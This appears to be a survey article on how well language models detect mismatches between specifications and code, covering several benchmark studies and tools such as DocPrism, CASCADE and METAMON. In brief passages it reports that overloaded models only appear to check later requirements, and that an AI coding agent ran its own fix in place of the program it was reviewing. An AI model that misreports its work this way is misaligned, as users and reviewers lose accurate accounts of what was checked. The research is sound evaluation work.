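# Can language models catch mismatches between natural-language specifications and code?

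## What a mismatch between specification and code is

A specification describes in ordinary language what a program should do. It can be as short as a one-line comment above a function or as long as a protocol standard; task descriptions and design documents count too. The implementation is the code meant to do what the specification describes. A mismatch is a place where the two disagree, whichever of them is wrong. Programmers have always looked for mismatches by reading both and comparing them. Language models can also read both, so researchers and security firms have begun to test whether they can do the comparison too.

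### Prose as the record of intent

Some engineers write formal specifications in a logical notation that a machine can check against the code, but most do not. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues from before the era of language models, observes that working testers seldom write specifications of any kind. Developers do write documentation for other people, but it is usually informal and often incomplete or ambiguous. Even that may be missing. *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) lists the availability of specifications as the main limitation of any method that needs one.

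When there is no proper specification document, the code itself still contains partial evidence of what it should do. The AI company Anthropic built an agent (a language model that uses tools in a loop to read files and run code until it finishes a task) and directed it to work out what functions should do from their names, comments, type annotations and docstrings, the short descriptions that programmers put at the top of a function. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, count a description as a specification only if people can inspect it. A docstring or a written requirement qualifies. A prompt such as "decide whether this output is correct" does not, because it describes nothing about the program, and neither does a model's unwritten guess about the code's purpose.

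Prose can also become outdated, as when a programmer changes the code without updating the comment above it, and the two no longer match. Sherlock, a company that runs code review competitions, has a rulebook called *Criteria for Issue Validity* that ranks the README, a code repository's introductory document, above the comments and allows a judge to declare a comment outdated. Its example is a comment promising that "a swap can never fail" in code built to support failing swaps. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) rejects the common assumption that each system has a single true standard of correctness, since engineers may disagree about what behaviour is right.

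### Four results of a comparison

*Spec-to-Code Compliance*, a checklist that the security firm Trail of Bits publishes for use with an AI coding tool, sorts the results of comparing code with its specification into four kinds. The code may satisfy a requirement, contradict it, leave it out, or do something that no document mentions.

An invented example has all four. Suppose a public library's rules contain two sentences: "A late book costs 20 cents a day, up to a maximum of 5 euros. Members aged 65 or over pay half." A programmer turns them into this function:

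```python
def late_fee(member, days_late):
    fee = 0.20 * days_late
    if member.age > 65:
        fee = fee / 2
    if days_late > 30:
        suspend_card(member)
    return fee
```

The code applies the daily rate as specified. It contradicts the discount rule by testing for an age above 65, so a member who is exactly 65 pays in full. It omits the 5-euro maximum, so a book 40 days late costs 8 euros. It also suspends the member's card after 30 days, which the rules don't mention.

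A mismatch doesn't show whether the code or the specification is wrong. Perhaps the library moved the discount to members over 65 last year, and the programmer updated the function but nobody updated the rules. Then the function is right and the rules need correcting. Trail of Bits treats every mismatch as either a bug or a documentation fix, and regards determining which it is as the real finding. That requires knowing what the library wants, which may not be written in either the rules or the code.

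Professionals write faulty natural-language specifications too. In *LLMs as verification oracles for Solidity*, Bartoletti, Lipparini and Pompianu (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the plain-English properties from two reports by the verification firm Certora and compared its verdicts with Certora's. In 12 cases the verdicts differed because the English did not match the formal rule that Certora's tool had checked. Some descriptions left out an assumption, and others had errors such as "less than" for "less than or equal to".

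For individual requirements, the Trail of Bits checklist has six finer verdicts: implemented, partial, contradicted, stronger than the specification, absent and undecidable. It rates "partial" as usually the most serious, because the requirement holds on every path that anyone would think to test and fails on one that nobody tried. The library discount is close to this, since it works for members aged 66, 70 and 80. "Absent" is reliable only if the search was thorough, because the missing check may be somewhere else. Another function might call `late_fee` and trim the result to 5 euros, for example. "Undecidable" means that the document doesn't settle what the code should do. The library's two sentences leave open whether the discount or the maximum applies first. If a 70-year-old returns a book 60 days late, the raw fee is 12 euros. She owes 2.50 euros if the library applies the maximum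 and then halves the fee, but 5 euros if it halves the fee first.

The checklist assigns each requirement to a separate agent. To judge one requirement, an agent has to read the code that enforces it, the functions that code calls and the functions that call it. The code for thirty requirements does not fit into a model's working memory at once. According to Trail of Bits, a model that tries to check them all checks the first few properly and only appears to check the rest, and the transcript does not show the difference. Undocumented behaviour like the card suspension needs a separate search that starts from the code, because a search that starts from the document is unlikely to find it.

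### Crashes, and programs that run smoothly

A bug oracle, which researchers usually call a "test oracle", is anything that shows a tester that a program's behaviour is wrong, such as a crash, a failed test or a written rule. A buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for it, is nearly always an error. Barr and colleagues call this kind of oracle implicit because it needs no specification and no knowledge of the program's subject. Fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and checks for failures, works because of implicit oracles.

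In one of its searches for unknown security flaws, Anthropic focused on memory corruption because crashes and memory-checking tools make such flaws easy to confirm. Logic errors are harder to confirm because the program keeps working.

`late_fee` also runs without crashing. A fuzzer could call it a million times with sensible ages and dates and get a number every time. The 8 euro fee is wrong only because it breaks the library's rules.

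Without a specification, one can record what the code does today and treat any later change as suspect. As Mughal and Bilal point out, this catches new bugs but not existing ones. A test recorded from `late_fee`, for example, would expect 8 euros for 40 days and pass. Asking a model to infer the requirements from the code has the same problem, because the code is then judged against itself. Even so, just over half of the 83 studies of language models as oracles that Mughal and Bilal reviewed use no specification to reach their verdicts. These methods can therefore work on undocumented code, but there is less to point to when someone disputes a verdict.

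To use a specification as an oracle, a tester breaks it into properties, which are single checkable statements. A property covers more than an example does. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* contrasts a test that sorting 1, 3, 2 gives 1, 2, 3 with the requirement that no element in any sorted list is larger than the next. An invariant is a rule that must hold throughout a program's run, such as "total shares never exceed total deposits" in an investment fund. Many invariants exist only in the developers' heads. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as a conflict between a program's behaviour and the implicit rules that govern it.

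A specification is a limited oracle. It doesn't help find bugs in behaviour it doesn't cover, and if it requires the wrong behaviour, correct code will appear to be wrong.

### Audits, contests and severity ratings

Much of the public evidence concerns smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain that hold and move assets by fixed rules. Developers usually cannot edit them after release, and victims have little hope of reversing a faulty contract's payments. Bartoletti and colleagues put the losses from vulnerabilities and flawed business logic at more than $6 billion, and note that logic errors account for the vast majority of losses in real attacks. Because the potential losses are so large, projects pay for reviews before release, and many publish the code, the documents and the reviewers' findings, a combination researchers rarely get for other kinds of software.

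In a professional audit, a small team examines the code for an agreed period. Trail of Bits' *Anatomy of a Report* describes a sample in which four engineers spend ten person-weeks and report 12 findings. The engineers rate each finding for severity (how much harm could follow) and difficulty (how hard the flaw is to exploit), and include an attack scenario and advice on repair. The firm later tests the repairs and adds the results. Clients choose whether to publish, and the firm's public collection holds more than 200 reviews. OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed one finance project from 8 to 17 June and reported 28 issues: none critical or high, seven medium, nine low and 12 notes.

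Auditors now use AI agents. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes a review at Trail of Bits for which agents spent six months building analysis tools and a formal model before the code review began. A recent "human" audit may therefore include a good deal of machine work, which matters to anyone who evaluates AI by comparing it with human audits.

An audit contest opens the same code to many reviewers at once. According to Code4rena's *Competitions*, the project puts up a prize pool, and anyone registered may report flaws for one to three weeks. A judge then decides which submissions are valid and how severe the flaws are, participants get 48 hours to comment, and the platform usually publishes the audit report with all the submissions. Code4rena claimed an average of more than 100 researchers per contest. It was the best-known platform of its kind, but ThreatCluster's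 *Immunefi Takes Over Code4rena's Bug Bounty Clients Amid Shutdown* dates the announcement of its closure to 13 May 2026, and AMBCrypto's *Immunefi takes over Code4rena’s ‘wardens’* reports that the security company Immunefi is absorbing its clients and researchers. Contests can also cover code other than smart contracts. The Ethereum Fusaka contest, for example, covered the software that runs the Ethereum network.

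Severity ratings measure a flaw's consequences. Code4rena's *Severity classifications* rates a flaw High if someone can steal or lose assets through it, and Medium if it impairs the system's function or could leak value under stated assumptions. A function that is "incorrect as to spec" but puts no assets at risk is rated low-risk. Sherlock requires a High finding to cost users or the project more than 1% of the sum concerned and more than $10, and a Medium finding more than 0.01% and more than $10. Projects can partly override this by listing in the README invariants that they want to hold even if a breach does little harm. For example, if the README allows an administrator to call a function once and the code allows two calls, the mismatch is a valid Medium.

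Platforms also differ in how they set severity. Sherlock ignores likelihood, while Cyfrin weighs impact against likelihood and concedes that the judge's discretion is pivotal. So the same mismatch can get different ratings on different platforms. Contest records are good evidence about mismatches that cost money, but they are poor evidence about other mismatches, which may barely appear in them.

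A published report is also not a full list of what is wrong with the code. The audit firm Zellic admits that, with limited time, its reviewers sometimes pass over minor problems in less critical parts. If a model reports something the experts didn't list, it may be a false alarm or a bug they missed.

### Recall, precision and contamination

Recall is the share of real mismatches that a checker finds. Precision is the share of the mismatches it reports that are real. A checker can do well on one and badly on the other.

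Suppose a project has 1,000 functions, of which 20 do not match their specifications. A checker finds 16 of the 20 and wrongly flags 98 of the other 980.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with a mismatch | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Functions without one | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

The checker catches 16 of the 20 mismatches, a recall of 80%, and clears 90% of the sound functions. But only 16 of its 114 reports are real, a precision of 14%. At half an hour each, reading the 98 false alarms takes 49 hours. Anthropic notes that invented bug reports are already an undue burden on the volunteers who maintain open-source software.

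The precision is low mostly because mismatches are rare. If 500 of the 1,000 functions were faulty, the same checker would find 400 of them and wrongly flag 50 correct ones, for a precision of 89%. Many experiments use test sets that are about half faulty, because balanced sets are convenient for measurement, so their precision figures do not apply to ordinary code. Plain accuracy is misleading when mismatches are rare, because a checker that never reports anything is still right on 98% of the original 1,000 functions.

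Readers of published figures also need to check which result the researchers count as positive. Bartoletti and colleagues count a property that holds as positive, so their precision is the share of "holds" verdicts that are correct, and their false positives are violations the model missed.

The Trail of Bits checklist tries to raise precision by sending each suspected mismatch to agents that did not report it. One rereads the code, another rereads the document, and the workflow drops any mismatch that either one refutes. The stated reason is that a model tends to favour its own findings when asked to check them. This may lower recall, since a mistaken refutation removes a real mismatch.

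Contamination is the presence of a test's answers in a model's training data, which can inflate its score. Evidence from smart contracts is especially exposed to it because the research relies on published reports that a model may have trained on. The usual defence is to test on reports newer than the model's training data. Bartoletti and colleagues did this for GPT-5, which has a training cut-off of 30 September 2024, using the two Certora reports, the latest available at the time. They add that the model often disagreed with Certora, which would be unexpected if it were repeating remembered answers.

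## Short programs judged against their task descriptions

The easiest version of the comparison gives a model a task description of a few sentences and one short function, and asks whether the function does what the description says. Haolin Jin and Huaming Chen have run this experiment twice. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), they showed three models only correct programs. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), they used five models and added a buggy version of every program. In both experiments, the models rejected many correct programs, and they usually rejected more when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix.

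### The programs and the prompts

The tasks come from three public sets of Python problems: HumanEval, with 164 handwritten problems; Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP); and QuixBugs, with 40 algorithms that each contain a known defect. All three include a reference solution for each problem, and Jin and Chen treated these solutions as correct.

Jin and Chen also needed buggy versions for the second experiment. An existing extension of HumanEval supplies one for each problem, and QuixBugs has its original defects. For MBPP, they took faulty opening sections of functions from another collection and joined them to the rest of the correct solution. Farrag (2026) replicates the second experiment in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* and describes one of the QuixBugs pairs. The function should return the greatest common divisor of two numbers by calling itself with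 smaller ones. Given 35 and 21, the buggy version calls itself with 14 (the remainder) and 21, then repeats that call and never finishes. The correct version puts the remainder second and returns 7.

Each model received the task and one program, and could not run code. The shortest prompt asked only for YES or NO. A second asked for a short explanation as well. The longest asked for a verdict and, if the verdict was NO, for an explanation that cited particular lines and for corrected code. In the second experiment, this prompt also told the model to ignore indentation errors and missing type annotations.

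### Rejections of correct code

In the first experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted 52% of the correct HumanEval programs when prompted only for a verdict, 22% when also prompted for an explanation, and 11% when prompted for a fix too. Its score fell between the shortest and longest prompts from 64% to 31% on MBPP and from 63% to 30% on QuixBugs. The other models changed much less. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash lost about six points on HumanEval, five on MBPP and none on QuixBugs. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 11 points on HumanEval, two on MBPP and five on QuixBugs, and it scored higher on MBPP when prompted for a verdict and an explanation (66%) than for a verdict alone (57%). Jin and Chen write that accuracy "consistently decreased" as the prompts grew, which is true of GPT-4o but too strong for the other two.

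Scoring models only on correct programs also rewards leniency, since a model that always answers YES gets 100%. The second experiment includes buggy programs, which such a model would get wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct programs that each model rejected when asked for a verdict alone / with an explanation / with an explanation and a fix.

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
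| GPT-4o | 26.2 / 58.5 / 73.2 | 35.9 / 74.1 / 87.9 | 35.0 / 45.0 / 60.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 / 23.2 / 34.1 | 34.7 / 35.1 / 39.6 | 25.0 / 22.5 / 32.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 / 34.1 / 36.0 | 58.5 / 55.7 / 62.3 | 40.0 / 40.0 / 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 / 86.6 / 84.1 | 74.7 / 91.9 / 88.2 | 52.5 / 87.5 / 77.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9 / 31.1 / 48.8 | 60.9 / 47.8 / 74.3 | 40.0 / 32.5 / 62.5 |

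Every model rejected more correct programs under the longest prompt than under the shortest, on every benchmark. The explanation alone made Llama far stricter but Mistral more lenient.

Averaged over models and benchmarks, the share of correct programs rejected rose from 41.9% to 51.0% to 60.7% as the prompt grew, while the share of buggy programs accepted fell from 11.5% to 8.7% to 7.9%. With longer prompts, the models caught a few more bugs but rejected many more correct programs. On HumanEval, GPT-4o accepted four fewer buggy programs under the longest prompt and rejected 77 more correct ones.

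The exact rates are unstable. When asked only for a verdict, GPT-4o rejected 48% of the correct HumanEval programs in the first experiment and 26% in the second. Within the second paper alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rejection rate on HumanEval under the longest prompt is 36% in one table and 46% in another. Jin and Chen warn that small changes in wording or formatting can shift the results.

### What the models object to

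Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 of the model's explanations for rejecting correct programs by what it claimed was wrong. In 48%, the model said that the logic was faulty, often without giving an input on which the code would fail. In 14%, it added a requirement that the task did not contain. In another 13%, it claimed a mistake at a boundary, such as "less than" where the code needed "less than or equal to", and in 12% it misread the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Most of these false alarms therefore look like real findings, because the model claims that the program gives wrong results.

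Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, put the same kind of question to 12 models about circuit designs in Verilog, a language for describing hardware, and gives a clear example of an invented defect. The design multiplies two 4-bit numbers by long multiplication in binary. For each digit of the second number that is 1, this line shifts the first number left by the digit's position and stores the result in an 8-bit slot:

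```verilog
assign temp[i] = mul_b[i] ? mul_a << i : 'd0;
```

The design is correct and passes its simulation tests, but Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected it with a stated confidence of 0.98, on the grounds that the shift cuts the result off at four bits. Suppose `mul_a` is 13, which is 1101 in binary. At position 2 the shifted value should be 110100, or 52. Cutting it off at four bits would leave 0100, or 4, and the product would be wrong. In an expression like this one, however, Verilog widens `mul_a` to the destination's 8 bits before shifting it, so no digits are lost. To dismiss the objection, a reviewer would have to know this rule or run the design.

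Other models in the same experiment rejected designs for violating timing, reset style or coding convention requirements that were not in the specification.

### Why a longer prompt may cause more false alarms

Jin and Chen call this tendency overcorrection. They suggest that requiring a model to justify its verdict and repair the code biases it toward finding something to repair. They inferred this from the error rates and the explanations but did not test it directly. The wording of a request can also matter on larger code. A bare instruction to "find bugs" in Ethereum client software, covered later, had an 88% false-alarm rate.

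The order of the answer may be part of the cause. The longest prompt requires the verdict first, so unless the model reasons privately beforehand, it writes NO before any of the explanation. In that case, the extra rejections must come from the request for an explanation and a fix, since the model has not yet worked anything out.

Mahmud tested the effect of answer order separately from that of tracing instructions on three models that give short answers (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4 31B). Telling them to trace the circuit step by step after giving the verdict lowered accuracy by about one point on average. Putting the explanation before the verdict, with no instruction to trace, raised it by eight points, and making both changes raised it by 13. GPT-4.1 went from rejecting 59% of correct designs to rejecting 19%, but it also went from missing 2% of buggy designs to missing 9%. Models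 that already reasoned at length before answering changed little.

The two remedies in the first experiment also have the model analyse the code before giving a verdict. One prompt has it list the obligations in the task and check the code against each. The other has it summarise what the task requires, describe what the code does, and compare the two. Neither asks for a fix. GPT-4o's score on correct HumanEval programs rose from 52% to 72% with the list and 85% with the comparison. But some scores fell on MBPP, where the list lowered GPT-4o's from 64% to 48% and the comparison lowered Gemini's from 67% to 63%.

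Jin and Chen attribute the new prompts' results to omitting the repair step and separating reading the task from auditing the code. Mahmud's results suggest that the order may also have contributed. The first experiment included no buggy programs, so it can't show whether the new prompts improved the models' judgement or only made them more likely to answer YES, and the second experiment didn't test those prompts again.

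### Verdicts that contradict their explanations

In the second experiment, Jin and Chen also measured whether each explanation supported its own verdict. They gave both to GPT-4o, told it not to judge the code, and had it label the pair consistent, contradictory or unclear. They counted contradictory and unclear pairs as inconsistent.

Asking for a fix raised the number of inconsistent answers from 11 to 17 for GPT-4o on HumanEval and from 60 to 89 for Claude on MBPP, but lowered it from 141 to 97 for Gemini on MBPP. In 93% of its 61 contradictions, GPT-4o answered NO but gave an explanation that implied the code was correct. In 88% of its 147, Gemini answered YES but described a defect. These counts depend on GPT-4o's grading of the explanations, including its own.

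Some contradictions probably arise because the model answers before working through the problem. In Mahmud's experiment, Gemma 4 accepted a circuit, then worked through its truth table in the explanation and concluded that the circuit was buggy. When the models wrote the explanation first, they resolved all 15 contradictions of this kind correctly.

Models can also reject a program correctly but diagnose the bug poorly. When models correctly rejected buggy programs, their explanations described the symptom correctly in at least 91% of cases for every model and benchmark, but matched the labelled bug category, such as "missing logic" or "value misuse", in only 38% to 75%. The category scores are low partly because a reviewer can identify the faulty line without choosing the benchmark's name for the fault. In Farrag's test of newer models, model judges rated 99.5% of explanations as identifying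 the actual change in the code.

### Running the proposed fix

The remedy in the second experiment uses the model's own fix as evidence. When a model answers NO and supplies a fix, a filter runs the original and fixed programs on the benchmark's tests and on extra inputs that GPT-4o generates from the task. If both programs pass and behave identically, the fix changed nothing that the tests can detect, so the filter changes the verdict to YES. It does the same if the original passes and the fix fails. If the original fails and the fix passes, the verdict stays NO. If both fail, the filter falls back on the benchmark's tests and lets the model judge again, up to twice.

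Jin and Chen report that the filter cut the average share of correct programs rejected from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. Acceptance of buggy code usually rose, by up to 2.5 points.

The filter differs from reading a specification and comparing it with code, because it requires something to run and some idea of the right output. Where good tests exist, they can often show whether a program matches its description without a model. Other methods derive the tests from documentation. Farrag found that the filter worked about as well with only the examples printed in the task as with the benchmark's hidden tests, so it may be useful where the specification includes examples.

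### The same programs with models from late 2026

Four of Jin and Chen's five models were already old or small when the second paper appeared, and newer models have since replaced them all. In November 2026 Farrag gave the same programs and prompts to six newer models: GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Flash, MiMo V2.6 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash. All six again rejected more correct programs when the prompt asked for an explanation and a fix, but they rejected far fewer overall than the earlier models did.

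Farrag also checked the answer key, and found serious faults in it:

- **Tests that never ran.** The released MBPP tests define their checks but never call them, so any function that loaded passed.
- **Repeated tasks.** The 533 MBPP pairs cover only 91 different tasks, so one wrong label could count against a model several times.
- **Bugs in the indentation only.** More than half of the different buggy MBPP programs did not compile, mostly because of indentation errors, which the prompt tells the model to ignore. With the indentation restored, 28 of them were identical to a solution with no known defect.
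- **Faulty reference solutions.** Some of the programs labelled correct were wrong.

One MBPP task, for example, is to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. The reference solution returns 6 for an input of 7, but the factorial of 6 is 720, which is not divisible by 7. A model that rejected this program would be right, but the benchmark would count the rejection as a false alarm.

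Farrag first removed programs whose labels disagreed with stronger tests and added Java translations of the HumanEval tasks. Counterexamples then exposed defects in 79 of the programs still labeled correct after this audit. In 29 of 39 cases from one round of checks, a model that rejected the program had already identified the defect.

| Models and answer key | Correct programs rejected, verdict only | With explanation and fix |
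|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original key | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's six models, original key | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's six models, after the audit | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's six models, after the counterexamples | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The last row may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a model had rejected. The first two rows use the same programs and scoring, so bad labels alone cannot explain the difference between them. But the models, their settings and the system prompt all changed at once, and Farrag could not separate their effects. The longer prompt multiplied rejections of correct code by similar factors, 1.45 in the original experiment and 1.37 with the newer models on the same key.

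With the corrected labels, the newer models accepted only about 1% of buggy programs under either prompt. The longer prompt therefore caught almost no additional bugs, but it gave the developer a fix to try. When a model correctly rejected a buggy program, its fix passed the tests 93% of the time. Of the fixes for programs that were already correct, 29% broke the program or failed to run.

In the earlier example of 1,000 functions with 20 mismatches, a reviewer with Farrag's corrected rates would find nearly all 20. It would also raise about 36 false alarms when giving only a verdict, for a precision of roughly 35%, and about 58 when also giving an explanation and a fix, for a precision of roughly 26%.

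Stronger models seem to do better. Under the longest prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the audited correct programs, while the smaller Claude Haiku rejected 18.6%. Being able to run code did not guarantee better results. An OpenAI coding agent built on GPT-6.2 Astra accepted none of the buggy HumanEval programs but rejected 18% of the correct ones. In 168 of the 171 reviews where it used commands, it replaced the program under review with its own fix and ran only that, which can show that the fix works but not whether the original was broken.

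In Mahmud's hardware tests, also from November 2026, models differed widely in how often they rejected correct designs. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 2% of them, GPT-5.4 rejected 29% and GPT-4.1 rejected 59%. Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs.

The low rates of missed bugs may not carry over to ordinary software. Many of the bugs in these Python benchmarks were added deliberately to working code, and such bugs can be easier to spot than natural ones. On 42 designs for which Mahmud had both kinds, the 12 models together missed 28 of 504 natural bugs, which other language models had made while writing the code, but only 9 of 504 deliberate ones. The Python tasks have also been public for years, so the models may recognise standard solutions from their training data. Finally, each function is self-contained and comes with its full specification, unlike most code in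 a real project.

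## Comments and API documentation compared with library code

A library is a collection of functions for other programs to call, and its API documentation tells programmers what each function does. In Java, this documentation is a Javadoc comment above the function. Programmers write these comments for each other, so the comments are less complete than the task descriptions in the previous section. The functions also often depend on code elsewhere in the project.

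The function `startsWithAny` in Apache Commons Lang, a library of general-purpose Java functions, checks whether a text begins with any of several prefixes. According to its documentation, the check was "case insensitive", so "HELLO World!" should have matched the prefix "hell". In the code, the comparison was case sensitive, and the function returned false. The bug report, Apache Commons Lang's *StringUtils#startsWithAny has error in Javadoc*, proposed either correcting the documentation or calling a comparison that ignores case. The developers corrected the documentation.

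Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues (2026), in *CASCADE*, suspect that someone copied the wording from a function that does ignore case. Some documentation was certainly copied, because Apache Commons Lang's *endsWithAny is case sensitive* records the same error for a function that checks how a text ends, and that function's documentation contained the words "starts with".

A reader of `startsWithAny` can't easily see the mismatch, because the comparison happens in other functions several calls away. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini usually answered no when Kiecker and colleagues asked whether the code and documentation were inconsistent, but it sometimes also answered no when they asked whether the two were consistent. Once it gave the right reason for that second answer, by guessing how the comparison in those other functions worked.

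### What documentation leaves out

Documentation is useful because it is shorter than the code. Someone who wants to know whether a text begins with a prefix doesn't need to know how the function checks. Programmers therefore deliberately leave most of what a function does out of its documentation, so a checker that reports every difference will report nearly every function.

In *DocPrism*, Xu, Wahab and colleagues (2026) measured this on 1,991 functions from 20 popular open-source projects in Python, TypeScript, C++ and Java. With ordinary prompts, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B flagged 90% to 97% of the functions, depending on the language, and GPT-4.1 flagged 82% to 91%. A typical complaint was that the documentation for a function in Tesseract, a text-recognition program, doesn't mention that the function moves to the start of a list before fetching an item. This complaint is true, unlike the invented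 defects behind overcorrection, but callers don't need to know about the move.

Xu and colleagues sort the differences into three kinds, all of which occur in the `late_fee` example. In their terms, the missing 5-euro maximum is an "over-promise" by the documentation, the wrong age limit is a "direct mismatch", and the undocumented card suspension is an "under-promise". Their tool, DocPrism, reports over-promises and direct mismatches and discards under-promises.

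Telling the model to leave out under-promises didn't work. Two of the researchers had labelled 52 Python functions beforehand. When the prompt defined the three kinds and prohibited under-promises, the model still flagged 98% of these functions, and 28% of the issues it reported were under-promises.

DocPrism instead gives the model a form to fill in. The model summarizes the documentation and the code, then answers a yes-or-no question about each kind of difference, giving the relevant passages and an explanation. It can list undocumented code under the question about undocumented code, and an ordinary program then deletes that part of the form. With this method, the share of the 52 functions flagged fell to 14%. Having the model label its own complaints and deleting those it labelled as under-promises still left 48% flagged, partly because the model labelled some omissions as direct mismatches.

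DocPrism flagged 337 of the 1,991 functions in the full set (17%), and 211 of those had a real mismatch, a precision of 63%. Precision was 70% in TypeScript, 66% in Python, 58% in Java, and 56% in C++. In one real mismatch, from the web service testing tool Hoppscotch, the documentation described the return value as the highest position plus one, but the code didn't add the one.

The researchers made these judgements themselves, usually one person per function, and the projects' developers did not confirm them. When two researchers judged the same 200 functions separately, they mostly agreed. Judging a flagged function took 5 to 15 minutes, so at ten minutes each, a project would spend about 21 hours on the 126 false alarms.

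Nobody examined the functions that DocPrism didn't flag, so its recall on the large set is unknown. The 52 labelled functions included only about six with a mismatch, too few for a useful estimate of recall. But at least 11% of the documented functions in these well-maintained projects had a mismatch, counting only the 211 confirmed ones.

Nearly half of DocPrism's false alarms came from faulty reasoning. In one case, the documentation said that programmers should use a function together with another routine, and the model flagged the code for not implementing this. Another 35% arose because the function called code that the model wasn't given. For example, a function in the Python library Requests prints "bug information" that it gets by calling `info()`, and the model flagged it because `info()` might not supply any. DocPrism would have had the same difficulty with `startsWithAny`, because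 the decisive comparison is also in code that the model wouldn't have been given.

Discarding under-promises has a drawback too. A library member would want to know about the card suspension, but DocPrism would delete it along with the trivial details.

How DocPrism compares with an earlier tool, C4RLLaMA, depends heavily on the test set. C4RLLaMA is a language model trained to detect mismatches between Java code and comments. The usual test set uses changes in which a programmer edited both the code and the comment. It pairs the old comment with the new code and labels the pair inconsistent, although the two never existed together in a project. On a sample from this set, C4RLLaMA had a precision of 83% and DocPrism 78%. On 500 Java functions with their real documentation, C4RLLaMA flagged all of them, and its precision on a sample was 8%, compared with 58% for DocPrism.

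### Turning documentation into tests

Other tools turn the prose into executable code. Kiecker and colleagues built CASCADE, which uses a model to list the behaviours the documentation describes and write a test for each, about eight per function. One test might check that `startsWithAny` returns true for the text "HELLO World!" and the prefix "hell". When CASCADE runs the tests on the real code, this one fails.

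A failed test may mean only that the model misread the documentation. CASCADE therefore deletes the function's body, has the model write a new one from the documentation, and runs the same tests on the new version. It reports a mismatch only if at least one test fails on the old code and passes on the new. The "hell" test meets this condition because the new version ignores case.

If the model had wrongly assumed that a text must begin with all the prefixes, it might have written a test that expects false for "hello world!" with "he" and "world". Both versions of the code would return true, so the test would fail on both and CASCADE would ignore it. If any test passes on the old code but fails on the new, CASCADE treats the new code as unreliable and reports nothing for that function.

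To build a test set, Kiecker and colleagues read 4,474 recorded changes in 28 Java projects, looking for functions whose documentation a developer had corrected without changing the code. They found 107 such functions and got 71 of them to run. As consistent examples, they used those 71 functions with the corrected documentation and 743 neighbouring functions they presumed correct. The table gives results for a set in which half the functions are inconsistent and for one in which a tenth are.

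| Method | Precision, half inconsistent | Precision, one in ten inconsistent | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, asked whether there is an inconsistency | 56% | 10% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, asked whether the two are consistent | 53% | 15% | 67% |
| The same question, with the surrounding class included | 55% | 20% | 46% |
| At least three of four such prompts agree | 61% | 17% | 37% |
| DocChecker, a model trained for the task | 49% | 10% | 96% |
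| C4RLLaMA | 53% | 13% | 41% |
| CASCADE, using GPT-4.1 mini | 88% | 39% | 21% |

DocChecker had the highest recall because it flagged almost everything. Whenever it correctly flagged a function with faulty documentation, it also flagged the corrected version.

CASCADE caught 15 of the 71 mismatches and raised two false alarms on the 71 corrected versions. With the tests alone, it caught 41 and raised 27 false alarms. Adding the rewritten function removed nearly all the false alarms but also almost two thirds of the correct detections. In the two false alarms that remained, the tests and the rewritten function relied on the same wrong assumption about something the documentation left open. The same model had written both, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement between two independent readers of the documentation.

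Kiecker and colleagues also ran versions of CASCADE on current open-source projects, mostly with the weaker GPT-4o mini. Across nine projects in Java, C# and Rust, it flagged 74 of 7,756 functions. The researchers judged 30 of these to be real mismatches, a precision of 41%, and considered 17 of the 30 too minor to report. They reported the other 13, and the projects have fixed 10. They also describe `startsWithAny` as a mismatch that CASCADE found, but a user had already reported it on Apache's tracker, which lists version 3.5 as the fix.

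In some of the new cases, the code was wrong. Bogus, a C# library that generates artificial data, has a function that should return a random whole number between two limits. A rounding error made it crash when the lower limit was near the top of the permitted range. In RustQuant, a finance library, a function that sets a value returned the change from the old value, but the documentation didn't mention this. CASCADE's tests checked for the new value, which is what most programmers would expect, and the developers improved the documentation.

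### Judging recorded behaviour

*METAMON* (Lee, An and Yoo, 2025) uses a model to check whether the code's behaviour fits the documentation. A conventional test generator, EvoSuite, runs each function on chosen inputs and records the results as tests. Like the recorded `late_fee` test, these tests pass on the code they came from even if that code has bugs. METAMON therefore gives GPT-3.5 each recorded result and the documentation, but not the code, and asks whether the result is correct.

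In one example, the function should extract the package name from the full name of a Java class, so "line.separator" should give "line". Lee and colleagues changed the code so that it returned "ine" instead. The model has to recognise from the documentation that "ine" is wrong.

METAMON presents each result to the model in two opposite forms. For example, one test states that the result equals "ine", and the other states that it does not. The model judges each form five times, and METAMON combines the answers into a score. If the model accepts both statements, its answers cancel out. Without the negated form, a low score was no better than chance at identifying wrong results.

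METAMON's test set had 9,482 pairs of recorded tests and documentation from five Java projects, and inserted faults had made half of the recorded results wrong. Precision was 72% and recall was 48%. With the same error rates, precision would be about 22% if only one result in ten were wrong. A stricter threshold raised precision on the test set to 93% but cut recall to 20%.

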